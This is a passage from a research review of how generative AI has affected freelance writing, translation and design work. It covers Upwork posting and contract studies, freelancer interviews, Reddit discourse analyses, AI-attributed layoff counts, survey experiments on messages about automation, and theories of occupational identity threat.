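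The 30% figure follows from the working paper's averages for the logarithm of weekly posts in each country. After ChatGPT's release, the average was 0.49 lower for writing and about 0.13 lower for the three comparison groups. The difference of 0.36 corresponds to a 30% fall relative to the comparison groups, because e^(−0.36) is about 0.70.

This calculation gives every country the same weight, however few jobs its clients post, and that affects the result for design. After the image generators appeared, graphic design's share of all posts in the sample rose from 22% to 24%, and the share of the comparison group (data entry, audio and video) rose in about the same proportion. By a simple count of posts, graphic design therefore barely fell relative to that group, whereas writing still fell by nearly 30%. A simple count can't replace the full statistical model, but it makes the result for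 writing look much firmer than the one for design.

### Why one study found a few per cent and the other 30%

Most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. Demirci and colleagues found that clients awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. Suppose clients post 1,000 writing jobs and fill 250. If posts fall by 30% to 700, but more freelancers bid for each and clients fill a third, they still hire about 233 people, so a 30% fall in demand reduces completed work by only about 7%.

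In an article for Imperial College London, Zhu argues that job posts are a better measure of what employers want than accepted jobs, because the number of jobs freelancers accept also depends on their skills. But accepted jobs are more relevant to fear of lost income. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles still active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had given up and closed their account. Their data also end three months earlier than the job-post data, when the effect was still growing, and some of their "less affected" freelancers may have lost work to ChatGPT too. These limitations would all make their estimates of the effect too low.

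Neither study covered work that freelancers found elsewhere. A copywriter who gets most commissions from regular clients by email may have lost much more or much less than either study implies.

The journal version of the postings study, *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), adds that competition for work increased and that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid. Zhu suspects that clients now give AI the simpler, shorter jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a supporting study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found the sharpest falls in short writing and translation jobs.

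Average pay per job can rise without any freelancer getting a better rate. If clients post ten jobs at $50 and ten at $200, the average is $125. If five of the $50 jobs disappear, the average rises to $150, even though there are fewer jobs and clients spend less in total.

### Writers, translators and illustrators since then

The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI and Upwork staff. It reports that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. The table below gives shares of all Upwork posts for the following year, along with earlier shares calculated from the changes the paper reports. The last column gives each category's share of a sample of ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026.

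| Type of work | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% | 14.5% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% | 10.2% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% | 5.9% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% | 0.2% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% | 2.3% |
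| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% | 1.0% |

Content writing lost almost a third of its remaining share in a single year that began more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Illustration lost share more slowly, and graphic design lost hardly any. The types of work that people most often use ChatGPT for generally lost the most share, but web design was an exception, perhaps because clients use specialised AI tools for it. Chin and colleagues matched 63 types of work over a longer period, and 20 of them did not fit the pattern either. A category can also lose share because others grow faster.

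Translators were among the first to lose work. *AI and Jobs* (2023) reports that freelance translators' work and earnings fell significantly after ChatGPT's release, while web developers' rose. To explain the difference, it argues that improvements in AI help freelancers until the technology passes a certain level in their field, and hurt them after that. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the same contrast in data up to October 2023, and adds that some freelancers gained by offering services that complement AI.

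The rise for web developers is hard to reconcile with the 21% fall in software and web posts that Demirci and colleagues found. Developers may have each taken on more of the remaining jobs because ChatGPT let them work faster.

### Skill and reputation count for less

Price may now matter more to clients, and skill less. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers who won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They divided each profile into four parts:

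- self-presentation, such as the freelancer's title, description and listed skills
- credentials, meaning education, past employment and portfolio
- reputation, meaning ratings, badges and comments from earlier clients
- price, the posted hourly rate.

A language model turned the text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance which degrees or skills mattered. For each quarter, they used the numbers to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win, and tested the predictions on freelancers they had left out when fitting the prediction model.

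Next they divided each prediction among the four parts of the profile. Suppose a profile had only two parts, reputation and price. A copywriter's reputation alone raises the prediction 0.3 above the average, price alone raises it by 0.1, and both together raise it by 0.5. Reputation adds 0.3 if it is counted first and 0.4 if it is counted after price, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. Price adds 0.1 if it is counted first and 0.2 if it is counted second, so it contributes 0.15. These contributions are called Shapley values, and they always sum to the difference between the prediction and the average.

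Siddiq and Zhang also compared how the contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed work. They measured exposure with alpha, which counts only tasks a language model can speed up by itself. In translation, the most exposed work, freelancers' contracts fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work. The combined contribution of self-presentation, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, and that of price rose by 1.1%. In the year to March 2026 the changes were larger, at −10.1% and +1.8%. Content writing scores 0.615 on alpha and translation 0.80, so under the model these effects are about three-quarters as large for content writers.

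These figures are weaker evidence about clients' priorities than they seem. A profile that describes someone as an experienced translator shows their occupation as well as their skill. If clients ordered fewer translations, that description would predict fewer contracts, and its contribution would fall even if clients still chose among translators exactly as before. Siddiq and Zhang accept that the contributions must fall along with demand, and put more weight on the rise in the contribution of price. But that contribution could also rise for translators without any change specific to AI, if translators charge less than the average freelancer and high rates stopped being a sign of high demand across the whole platform.

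In a second, more direct test, Siddiq and Zhang divided freelancers into halves by how strongly their skills and reputation had predicted contracts before ChatGPT. In the most exposed work, demand for the stronger half fell by a further 6% relative to the weaker half, and by 10% in the final year. Demand also moved towards freelancers with lower rates, but this shift was clear only in the final year, when it was about 8%.

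To test how often chance would produce such results, the researchers shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 types of work 2,000 times. Even for the final year, 17% of the shuffles gave an effect on skill at least as large as the actual one, and 12% did so for price. Only 0.5% gave effects that large for both at once. The evidence that clients now care less about skill is therefore suggestive, and it has grown stronger with time.

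The study also concerns text more than images. It treats graphic design (alpha of 0.00) and illustration (0.05) as almost unexposed. If Midjourney reduced demand for illustrators, comparing writers with them would understate the effect on writers.

### When the market stops confirming expertise

An employed copywriter has a job title, colleagues and a manager who can confirm that they are good at their work. A freelancer relies more on ratings, repeat orders and the rates clients accept. If a long record of satisfied clients no longer brings in work, the freelancer loses both income and outside confirmation of their expertise. Contract data don't measure how freelancers feel about this, and some will stay confident in their skill while orders fall.

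For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Only three directly described pressure to lower their prices. One marketing freelancer said that when she asked clients why they offered her less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can make that argument even if they don't use AI or are wrong about what it can do. A former graphic designer said his community had an informal rule that nobody would design a logo for under five dollars, but people now did it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva.

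Sixteen of Hasan's interviewees said that AI was replacing freelance work, but 11 of them thought it mainly threatened others, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks or people in other fields. This belief lets freelancers keep thinking that their skill protects them. Hui and colleagues found no sign that skill protected writers and designers on Upwork. Freelancers in Kenya also reported fiercer competition in a survey of 52 people and 20 follow-up interviews. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) reports that their concern about losing work depended partly on how they adapted their skills and used AI.

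Freelancers who keep their clients may still find their work changed. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients increasingly produce drafts with AI and pay freelancers less to correct them than they once paid for original work. Translators went through this earlier, when agencies began paying them a lower rate to correct machine translations. Finding an error in a fluent text can take more care than translating from scratch, yet clients tend to see correction as the easier job. Rajpal adds that writers who spend their days correcting drafts get less practice at writing. This account of how freelancers lose skill is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that draws partly on unfinished interviews and does not measure the loss.

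### Growth in AI-related contracts

Upwork emphasises the work that AI creates. In 2025 it told Axios that freelancers' earnings from AI-related jobs had risen 25% in a year, and that people doing such work earned over 40% more per hour than others (Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*). Upwork makes its money from freelance contracts and OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so both companies benefit if people believe AI is good for freelancers.

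In the companies' own joint study, Chin and colleagues found a smaller difference in pay. Clients offered hourly rates about 9% higher for AI-related jobs, and only 1.5% higher when they compared jobs of the same type posted in the same month. Offered rates are not earnings, but a freelancer deciding whether to take up AI would do better to expect an increase near 1.5% than 40%. The extra money seems to come mainly from bigger projects. Fixed-price budgets were 52% higher after the same adjustment, and freelancers hired by the hour worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

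Few of those projects suit a copywriter. The largest group of tasks in AI-related posts in 2025, at 17.8%, was building chatbots and machine-learning models. Video production and social media campaigns gained share between 2023 and 2025, while AI-generated written content lost share. An illustrator who can edit video may therefore have better prospects than a writer who has learned to prompt a chatbot. Upwork's research director told Axios that the gains typically went to people with previous experience in the field. The figures do not measure how many people who lost writing work found AI-related work instead.

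### How far the results apply to employees

In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) regards freelance platforms as an early warning for offices. He argues that AI most threatens narrow, standardised tasks, wherever people do them. A legal translator who also understands the risks of a badly worded contract is harder to replace than someone who sells translation by the page. Junior office staff also do many narrow tasks, such as summarising documents and drafting reports. Hiring of young people in exposed occupations has slowed, which fits his argument but may have other causes.

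Hui and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to traditional jobs. According to the 2025 review, platforms cover a small part of the labour market and leave out most teamwork. In Denmark, employees who used chatbots had seen no measurable change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance writing on the platforms had been falling for most of that time.

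Freelancers' loss of work may protect some employees for a while. If a copywriter employed by a furniture retailer can now write the newsletters with a chatbot, the retailer can drop the freelancer who used to write them, which saves money and keeps its employee busy.

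## How the fear spreads: forum posts, announcements and experiments with messages

A copywriter who has lost no work can still become afraid of losing it. They may try a chatbot and see what it can do, or notice that colleagues and clients have started to work differently. Their employer or an AI company may announce that AI will replace staff. They may also read about AI and jobs in the news or on a forum.

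The evidence on these four routes is uneven. Surveys of people who use AI conflict, and they cannot show whether use causes fear. Evidence on the effect of changes among colleagues and clients comes mainly from interviews and anecdotes, such as those about Bangladeshi freelancers whose clients used AI as an argument for paying less. Employers' announcements are easy to count, but hardly anyone has measured how they affect the workers who hear them. Researchers have run randomised experiments only on reading. Chance decides who sees a message in these experiments, so researchers can attribute later differences in fear to the message.

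### What people write on Reddit

*AI as a threat?* (2025) analyses posts from 2009 to 2024 in 72 Reddit forums (subreddits), each for a single occupation, from actuaries to firefighters. Many posters worried about losing their jobs, but posters also increasingly described using AI at work and being willing to adapt.

Concern about displacement was lower in occupations that rely heavily on mathematics and problem-solving. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that concern rises with exposure, because computer and mathematical occupations have some of the highest exposure scores. Exposure may still raise concern in these occupations, but workers' confidence in learning new tools could lower it by more. The study also found that ChatGPT's release changed how people discussed AI. It used the synthetic control method, which combines unaffected cases into a comparison that followed the same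 path before the event. Unaffected occupations are hard to find here, because ChatGPT probably affected discussion in most of them.

In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected 122,506 posts that mentioned AI from 80 subreddits for creative communities, dated April 2022 to February 2025. They read a sample of 900 conversations and used Claude to sort the full set by theme. More than half of the conversations were about getting AI tools to work. A much smaller theme, "ethics and responsible use", included AI's impact on jobs. Its share rose from 4.3% to 8.3% around the release of ChatGPT, and the number of such conversations rose from 70 in October 2022 to 276 in December.

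Fear of job loss can explain only part of that rise. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 36 of the 93 ethics conversations concerned AI's impact on employment, creative work or education. The rest covered matters like copyright, bias and misuse. If the same share of ethics conversations concerned AI's impact in December 2022, there were about 107 of them among that month's roughly 3,300 conversations, or 3%. One of the 36 posters wanted help answering people who said that AI "steals" artists' jobs. The portrait app Lensa became popular at about the same time and started arguments over artistic credit, so ChatGPT was not the only possible cause of the rise.

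Other events also affect how much people talk, so the amount of talk is only a rough measure of fear. Ethics conversations fell from 411 in April 2023 to 196 in June, when Reddit users were protesting against new charges for third-party apps. Illustrators' worry had presumably not halved in those two months. Liu and colleagues avoid strong causal claims because so many things affect what people discuss on a public forum.

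The choice of forums also affects the results. Some of the 80 were devoted to products like ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, whose members had already chosen to use AI. Practical questions about tools made up 59% of conversations on those forums, compared with 43% on general creative forums. Some communities restrict AI-generated content, which pushes discussion of AI towards enthusiasts' forums.

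*ECHO*, a project by Varun Rao and colleagues at Princeton University, found far more talk of lost work because it looked specifically for anecdotes about AI and work. The researchers used a language model to help search over 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from 20 subreddits, dated from December 2022 to July 2024.

| Forums | People losing work to AI | Changing career or role | Using AI to work better | Share about losing work |
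|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatives | 773 | 119 | 330 | 63% |
| Professionals | 589 | 389 | 482 | 40% |
| Educators | 63 | 60 | 332 | 14% |

Writers probably supplied many of the anecdotes from the creative forums, since seven of the eleven forums are for writers or journalists and only one is for visual artists. The high share of these anecdotes that were about losing work fits the fall in demand for freelance writing on Upwork, but it doesn't show what share of writers lost work. Several people may have told the story of the same dismissed colleague, and fewer than one in 40,000 of the posts and comments contained an anecdote about losing work.

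We cannot estimate how many workers are afraid from forum posts, because the people who post are not typical. A freelancer who has just lost a client has more reason to write about it than one with plenty of orders. People also don't always post what they believe. They exaggerate to win an argument or get sympathy, and someone who writes cheerfully about adapting may be applying for other jobs. Posts are better evidence of what a worried worker would find on a forum. A copywriter looking for other writers' experiences of AI would find many stories of lost work, whether or not those stories are representative.

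### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, which is 41% lower than a year earlier. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reports in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) that employers attributed 142,393 of those cuts to AI, 160% more than a year earlier. AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%. A worker who noticed only the AI layoffs would have seen a surge, even though total announced cuts fell.

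The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI cannot have become that much better at replacing people in a month, so a few large announcements probably explain most of the jump. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the Challenger firm's Andy Challenger as saying that "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies" were now citing AI. More workers may therefore be hearing employers in their own industry attribute job cuts to AI.

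These numbers are small compared with ordinary job loss. About 1.1% of American workers, well over 1.5 million people, become unemployed each month. November's AI-related cuts equal little more than 1% of that number, and some will not take effect for years. For writers, the figures are mixed. Media companies announced 63% fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, but news organisations, which Challenger counts as part of the media, announced 9% more.

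An employer's claim that AI caused layoffs is also weak evidence that it did. Zillman describes "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, partly to impress investors. Investors do not seem very impressed. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma describes a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by listed American companies over five years. On average, share prices barely reacted to the layoffs, although a few companies, such as the payments firm Block, saw large gains.

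Ma and his colleagues also found that announcements of AI investment and of AI-related layoffs increased together. But some companies cut staff before investing, to free up money for AI. In those cases AI was a real reason for the layoffs even though it was not yet doing anyone's work. If a retailer dismissed its copywriter to pay for a software licence, the copywriter could rightly blame AI, but the dismissal would not show that a chatbot could do the job.

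Most executives report little effect from AI so far. Ma cites an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% believed that it had not yet raised productivity at their company, and Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reports that more than 90% saw no impact on employment. The layoff announcements could still be true, because a few large employers can account for thousands of cuts while most firms make none. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the data company Lightcast that employers should name the work that AI changes. Staff could check such an explanation, since the people who edit the retailer's product pages, for example, would know whether a chatbot now drafted them.

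When companies blame layoffs on AI, workers hear that explanation whether or not it is true. Melody Wilding, an executive coach quoted by Zillman, says her clients' worries seem to spike when big companies announce layoffs. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, blamed AI when he laid off 40% of his staff and predicted that other companies would come to the same conclusion, so his warning also applied to workers at other companies. Some chief executives reportedly mention AI because they expect that doing so will push the remaining staff to adopt it, but Hans De Witte, a work psychologist, told Zillman that there is "massive" evidence that insecurity lowers performance.

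Ma's team looked for workers' reactions in millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Ma attributes this largely to fear for jobs, but people may mention AI mainly when it annoys them, and a complaint about a bad chatbot is not a sign of job insecurity. It would be more convincing to survey the same workers about their jobs shortly before and after a competitor announced AI layoffs.

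News coverage carries these announcements, along with forecasts, far beyond the companies concerned. For *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity read 28 of the research publications that news and opinion articles cite most often. It classified 13 as finding that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, and argues that the direst predictions get the most attention. It also cites Quinnipiac University polls in which the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Alarming coverage may have caused part of that rise, but so may people's own experience at work.

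### Telling workers about their own occupation

In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) tested how workers respond to learning how much of their occupation technology could do. In May and June 2022, they asked 3,012 employed people in Germany to estimate what percentage of their occupation's core tasks computers or machines could perform. A randomly chosen group then read the percentage that experts had calculated for that occupation. All participants then answered questions about their job prospects and training plans.

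About 67% of people underestimated the experts' figure by more than five percentage points, while 21% overestimated it by that much. People made similar guesses whatever their occupation, so the gap was widest in occupations where technology could do most. Where at least half of an occupation's tasks could be automated, the median guess was 30% and the median expert figure was 75%. In other occupations, the median guess was 20% and the median expert figure was 25%. The experts' figures are also estimates, so part of the gap may be their error.

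Reading the figure raised concern about the future by 0.097 standard deviations, enough to move a typical respondent from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of concern. Among workers in highly automatable occupations, concern rose by 0.159 standard deviations, mainly because they became more worried that technology would replace many of their tasks and that their job would disappear within a few years. There was no clear change in other occupations.

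People in highly automatable occupations also became more willing to train. Their stated chance of taking a further-training course within two years rose by 4.6 percentage points, from about 38%, and their chance of retraining for another occupation rose by 5.2 points. But they were no more likely than the control group to open the information about courses and funding offered at the end of the survey. Lergetporer and colleagues did not track who actually trained. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the effects within highly automatable occupations remained significant, but the difference between those effects and the effects in other occupations did not.

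The experiment was about automation in general and took place before ChatGPT's release. The expert figures reflected what technology could do in 2019, when no widely used software could write a decent product page. We therefore do not know how writers or illustrators would react to an equivalent figure for generative AI.

### Forecasts and stories about AI

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, published in The Journal of Politics. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group got no date.

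Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. Their explanation fits *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public in which many respondents did not expect human-level AI for more than 20 years. But someone aged 30 in 2024 will be 66 in 2060, so the forecast hardly threatens the present jobs of most readers, even if they believe it.

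The date may have made little difference. With four equal groups of about 610 people, an effect must be at least about 0.11 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. The effect of the 2060 forecast could have been just above that threshold and the effect of the 2026 forecast just below it. Participants who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more concerned than those given a distant date, and when Menon and Zhang combined the three forecasts, they found a modest rise in concern. The safest interpretation is that a forecast worries people slightly, whether its date is near or distant. Participants' support for policies such as retraining or a basic income barely changed.

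Stories can also cause fear without making a forecast. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised experiment with 314 people in which reading narratives about AI controlling humans increased anxiety about being replaced by AI at work. The size of the effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use. In a second study of 1,189 people, those who saw AI as being in control also tended to be more anxious about replacement, but the study was observational, so it cannot show which came first.

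The stories may have had a larger immediate effect than the German figures. If the researchers split the 314 people into two equal groups, the difference in anxiety would usually need to be at least about 0.22 standard deviations to be statistically significant. But small experiments that reach significance tend to overstate the true effect, and the anxiety a reader feels right after an unsettling story may not last until the next working day.

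Statistics about jobs in general had much less effect on beliefs. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and researchers from the central banks of Japan and South Korea surveyed full-time workers in Japan and the United States. Before receiving any information, workers in both countries expected generative AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five years. One group then read that experts expected it to replace 14% of jobs, and the other read that it could replace 47%.

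In Japan, people moved their one-year expectation by about 0.03 percentage points for each point of difference between their own answer and the experts'. Someone who began at 10% and read the 47% figure would have moved to about 11.1%. They adjusted longer-term expectations more. The small one-year change was reasonable, because an estimate that AI "could" replace nearly half of all jobs is not a forecast of how many it will replace by next year.

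Japanese workers who came to expect AI to replace more jobs also became more willing to use generative AI at work. American workers, especially graduates, became more pessimistic about future demand for labour but no more interested in using AI. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that the responses differed because the Japanese were further behind in using it. Only 31% of them used generative AI privately, compared with 69% of the Americans. The experiment measured expectations about jobs in general, so it does not show whether anyone became more afraid of losing their own.

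### Reassuring people with research

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tried to reduce people's concern. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who had a job or were looking for one. One group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study of industrial robots in 17 countries that found no fall in total hours worked.

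Concern about overall unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a control group that read nothing. People's concern about their own job did not change significantly. Another group read that technology shifts employment from less qualified to more qualified workers, and this had little effect on any of their views. About 90% of people already expected technology to affect workers unequally, so the message added little to what they believed.

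The reassurance might work less well today. Factory robots did not reduce total working hours, but that gives a copywriter little reason to feel safer, because total hours can hold steady while copywriters lose work. Arntz and colleagues questioned the American participants again four weeks later. Those who had read the reassuring text had not returned to their earlier level of concern, but the control group's views may have changed for some other reason, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted.

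### Why some messages change minds and others do not

The experiments differ in what they told people, when, and about which technology.

| Experiment | Participants | Message | Technology | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | 5,147 people, US and Germany, 2019 | Robots had not reduced total hours worked | Digital technology in general | Less concern about overall unemployment (−0.15 standard deviations); no clear change for own job |
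| Lergetporer and colleagues | 3,012 workers, Germany, 2022 | Share of own occupation's tasks that technology could do | Automation in general | More concern (+0.10; +0.16 in highly automatable occupations) |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 adults, US, March 2024 | AI able to replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | AI, before current models | Significantly more worry only for 2060 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Full-time workers, US and Japan | AI could replace 14% or 47% of jobs | Generative AI | One-year expectations moved by 3% of the gap in Japan |
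| *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* | 314 people | Stories of AI in control | AI | More anxiety about replacement |

A simple formula helps to explain most of these results:

new belief = old belief + weight × (message − old belief)

A message's effect depends on what people believed beforehand. It alarms those who expected something better, calms those who expected something worse, and has little effect on those who already agreed with it. This is why the German figures worried people in highly automatable occupations, who had guessed far too low, and hardly affected the rest. It is also why Arntz and colleagues' reassuring text lowered concern about unemployment among people who had been pessimistic or neutral about technology, but not among optimists.

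The weight depends on how credible and relevant people find the message, and can range from zero, when they ignore it, to one, when they accept it completely. It was about 0.03 for the one-year expectations in Japan. In Germany, we can estimate it from people's beliefs about their own jobs. In highly automatable occupations, those who received no information thought technology could do 30% of their core tasks. Reading the expert figure, which had a median of 75%, raised this by 13 percentage points. The weight was therefore roughly 13 / (75 − 30), or 0.29, nearly ten times the Japanese one.

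The comparison is rough because the questions and countries differed, but the German message had clear advantages. It described the present state of the reader's own occupation and came from a study of specific tasks, while the Japanese message was a general forecast about all kinds of jobs. Even in Germany, people's beliefs moved less than a third of the way toward what the message said. They may have had good reason, since they knew which of their own tasks differed from the occupation's average.

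A dramatic forecast can therefore have less effect than a moderate one. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2055 may give almost no weight to a forecast of 2026. People may have discounted Menon and Zhang's earliest date in the same way. AI has improved a great deal since March 2024, so people might now give more weight to a forecast of 2030.

The difference between personal and general information also helps explain why workers fear more for the economy than for themselves. In Arntz and colleagues' control group, workers' concern about their own jobs was closely related to features of the work, such as how routine it was. Their concern about overall unemployment was not, but in the United States it was related to political views. The study's reassuring text, which was about employment in general, significantly changed only the concern about overall unemployment.

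By the same reasoning, an announcement by their own employer should frighten workers more than almost any other message, because it is personal and comes from someone who knows the plans. Workers may discount a warning from an AI company, which understands the technology but also gains when people think its products are powerful. None of the five experiments compared messengers like these. The formula also doesn't fit the stories of AI in control, which gave readers no estimate to adopt and may instead have affected them by making them feel powerless.

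All of these experiments tested a single message, but workers have read about AI and jobs for years, so small effects could add up. If every article moved a reader's belief by 3% of the remaining gap, twenty articles would close 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, of it. The Japanese worker who began at 10% would then expect AI to replace about 27% of jobs within a year. In practice the effect would probably be smaller, because the twentieth article to repeat the same forecast gives the reader little new information.

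## Questionnaires, experiments and interviews on identity threat across occupations

A forecast or a round of layoffs may make someone fear for their job without changing how they see themselves. Some psychologists study whether people who expect to lose their job still feel part of the working population. Most of the newer research on AI is instead about whether people still feel skilled and valued in their occupation. The furniture retailer's copywriter could worry about both, for different reasons and perhaps with different effects.

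### How fear of unemployment could weaken identity

The best-tested theory of how job insecurity affects identity comes from Selenko, Mäkikangas and Stride (2017), in *Does job insecurity threaten who you are?* They start from social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, and treat employed people as one such group. People in secure jobs rarely think about being employed, but those who expect to lose their jobs think about it a good deal, because they may soon join the unemployed, a group many people look down on. They also have less in common with the typical employee, who doesn't worry about losing their job. According to the theory, they therefore identify less with the working population.

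The weaker identity should then itself reduce well-being and performance. Well-being should fall because feeling pushed out of a valued group is stressful. Performance should fall because people on the edge of a group make less effort to follow its norms, and one norm among employed people is to work hard.

To test this, the researchers surveyed British employees three times in 2014, two months apart, with 377 respondents in the first wave, 287 in the second and 254 in the third. Each time, people rated statements such as "Chances are I will soon lose my job" and "I see myself as a part of the working population". They also answered a standard questionnaire about strain and rated their own job performance. The researchers then tested whether insecurity in one wave predicted identity in the next, and whether identity in one wave predicted strain and performance in the next, controlling for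 each person's starting levels.

In *How Does Job Insecurity Affect Performance and Political Outcomes?*, Selenko and De Witte repeated part of the analysis with 632 British workers who answered in both June and October 2016. The table shows how many points each outcome changed by the next wave for every one-point difference in its predictor.

| Predictor and outcome | Selenko and colleagues, 2014 | Selenko and De Witte, 2016 |
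|---|---|---|
| Job insecurity (1–5) and identity as a working person (1–7) | −0.093 | −0.059 |
| Identity and strain (0–3) | −0.045 | Not measured |
| Identity and self-rated performance (1–5) | +0.077 | +0.097 |
| Identity and proactivity (1–5) | −0.009 (not significant) | Not measured |

All the other effects in the table are statistically significant but very small. The top of the insecurity scale is four points above the bottom. In the 2014 data, a worker at the top would have an identity about 0.37 points (4 × 0.093) weaker two months later than a worker at the bottom. After another two months, this weaker identity would have lowered performance by about 0.03 points (0.37 × 0.077) on a five-point scale and raised strain by less than 0.02 points, changes too small for a manager or doctor to notice. The effects could build up if insecurity lasted for years, and insecurity may also do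 harm in ways unrelated to identity.

One of the theory's predictions also failed. Selenko and colleagues had expected a weaker identity to reduce proactivity, such as suggesting improvements to the employer, more than it reduced ordinary performance, because proactivity is optional. They found no effect on proactivity. They suggested that it may depend on how strongly people identify with their own organisation, which they had not measured.

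They checked whether a weak identity might cause insecurity instead. In the 2014 data, identity did not significantly predict later insecurity, which fits the theory that insecurity comes first but does not prove that it weakens identity. A long illness, for example, could make someone feel less part of the workforce and more likely to lose their job.

Not everyone who fears losing a job expects to become unemployed. Selenko and colleagues point out that highly employable people may not see the unemployed as a group they could join. A programmer who expected to find another job within weeks would have little reason to feel less like a working person. If job searches in exposed occupations are getting longer, as Kaymak's figures suggest, the theory may now apply to more of the workers in those occupations.

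### Being employed and being good at something

The 2017 theory depends on the prospect of unemployment. It therefore covers a copywriter who expects to lose the job, but explains little about one who will keep it and spend the week correcting chatbot drafts.

Selenko and colleagues recognised this limit, and suggested that fear of losing valued features of a job might threaten a person's occupational identity more than their identity as an employed person. We therefore cannot infer from their small effects how much AI harms a designer's or programmer's sense of being good at the work. The harm could be larger, since many designers care more about being designers than about belonging to the working population, or smaller, if people can easily find something else in the job to be proud of. Researchers would have to measure both identities in the same workers to find out.

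Selenko, Bankins and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, offer a framework better suited to occupational identity. Their starting point is what AI does to a worker's tasks:

- AI can complement a task. A surgeon still operates, but with a live analysis of the video. The tool may make the surgeon better at the work and strengthen their identity, although they may have to learn new skills and unlearn old routines.
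- AI can replace a task. A loan consultant who was proud of deciding on loans worth millions of euros watches an algorithm take over the decisions. The consultant loses the activity through which they showed, to themselves and others, that they were an expert.
- AI can create a task, such as training the system or explaining its results to colleagues. Some people build a new identity around such work, while others mourn the old work and avoid the new.

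Losing a chore to AI can bring people closer to the work they want to do, so replacing a task is not always a threat. In the framework, how the employer introduces AI also matters. People adapt more easily when the change is gradual, when they have a say in it and when they can practise without being judged. Colleagues and professional bodies matter too, because a new identity is hard to keep up if nobody else recognises it. For example, a radiologist may come to see themselves as an information specialist, and that identity is easier to keep up if the hospital sees them that way too.

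This theory predates ChatGPT and is built from earlier research, with no new data. Its flexibility is also a weakness, because it allows the same chatbot to threaten or strengthen an identity depending on the task, the person and the employer, so almost any reaction would fit. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask people which tasks they valued before AI arrived, then see whether those who lost these tasks felt more threatened than those who lost other tasks.

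### Which changes feel threatening

Another group of researchers, also working before ChatGPT's release, studied which expected changes make people feel that AI threatens their identity. They drew six candidates from 49 earlier publications: loss of job security, status, skills, autonomy, and control, and changes to people's work. They added a seventh, "AI identity", which is how far people see working with AI as an indispensable part of themselves. They then asked 303 employees about all seven. Most of the employees were in Britain, and all had some experience of AI at work or at home.

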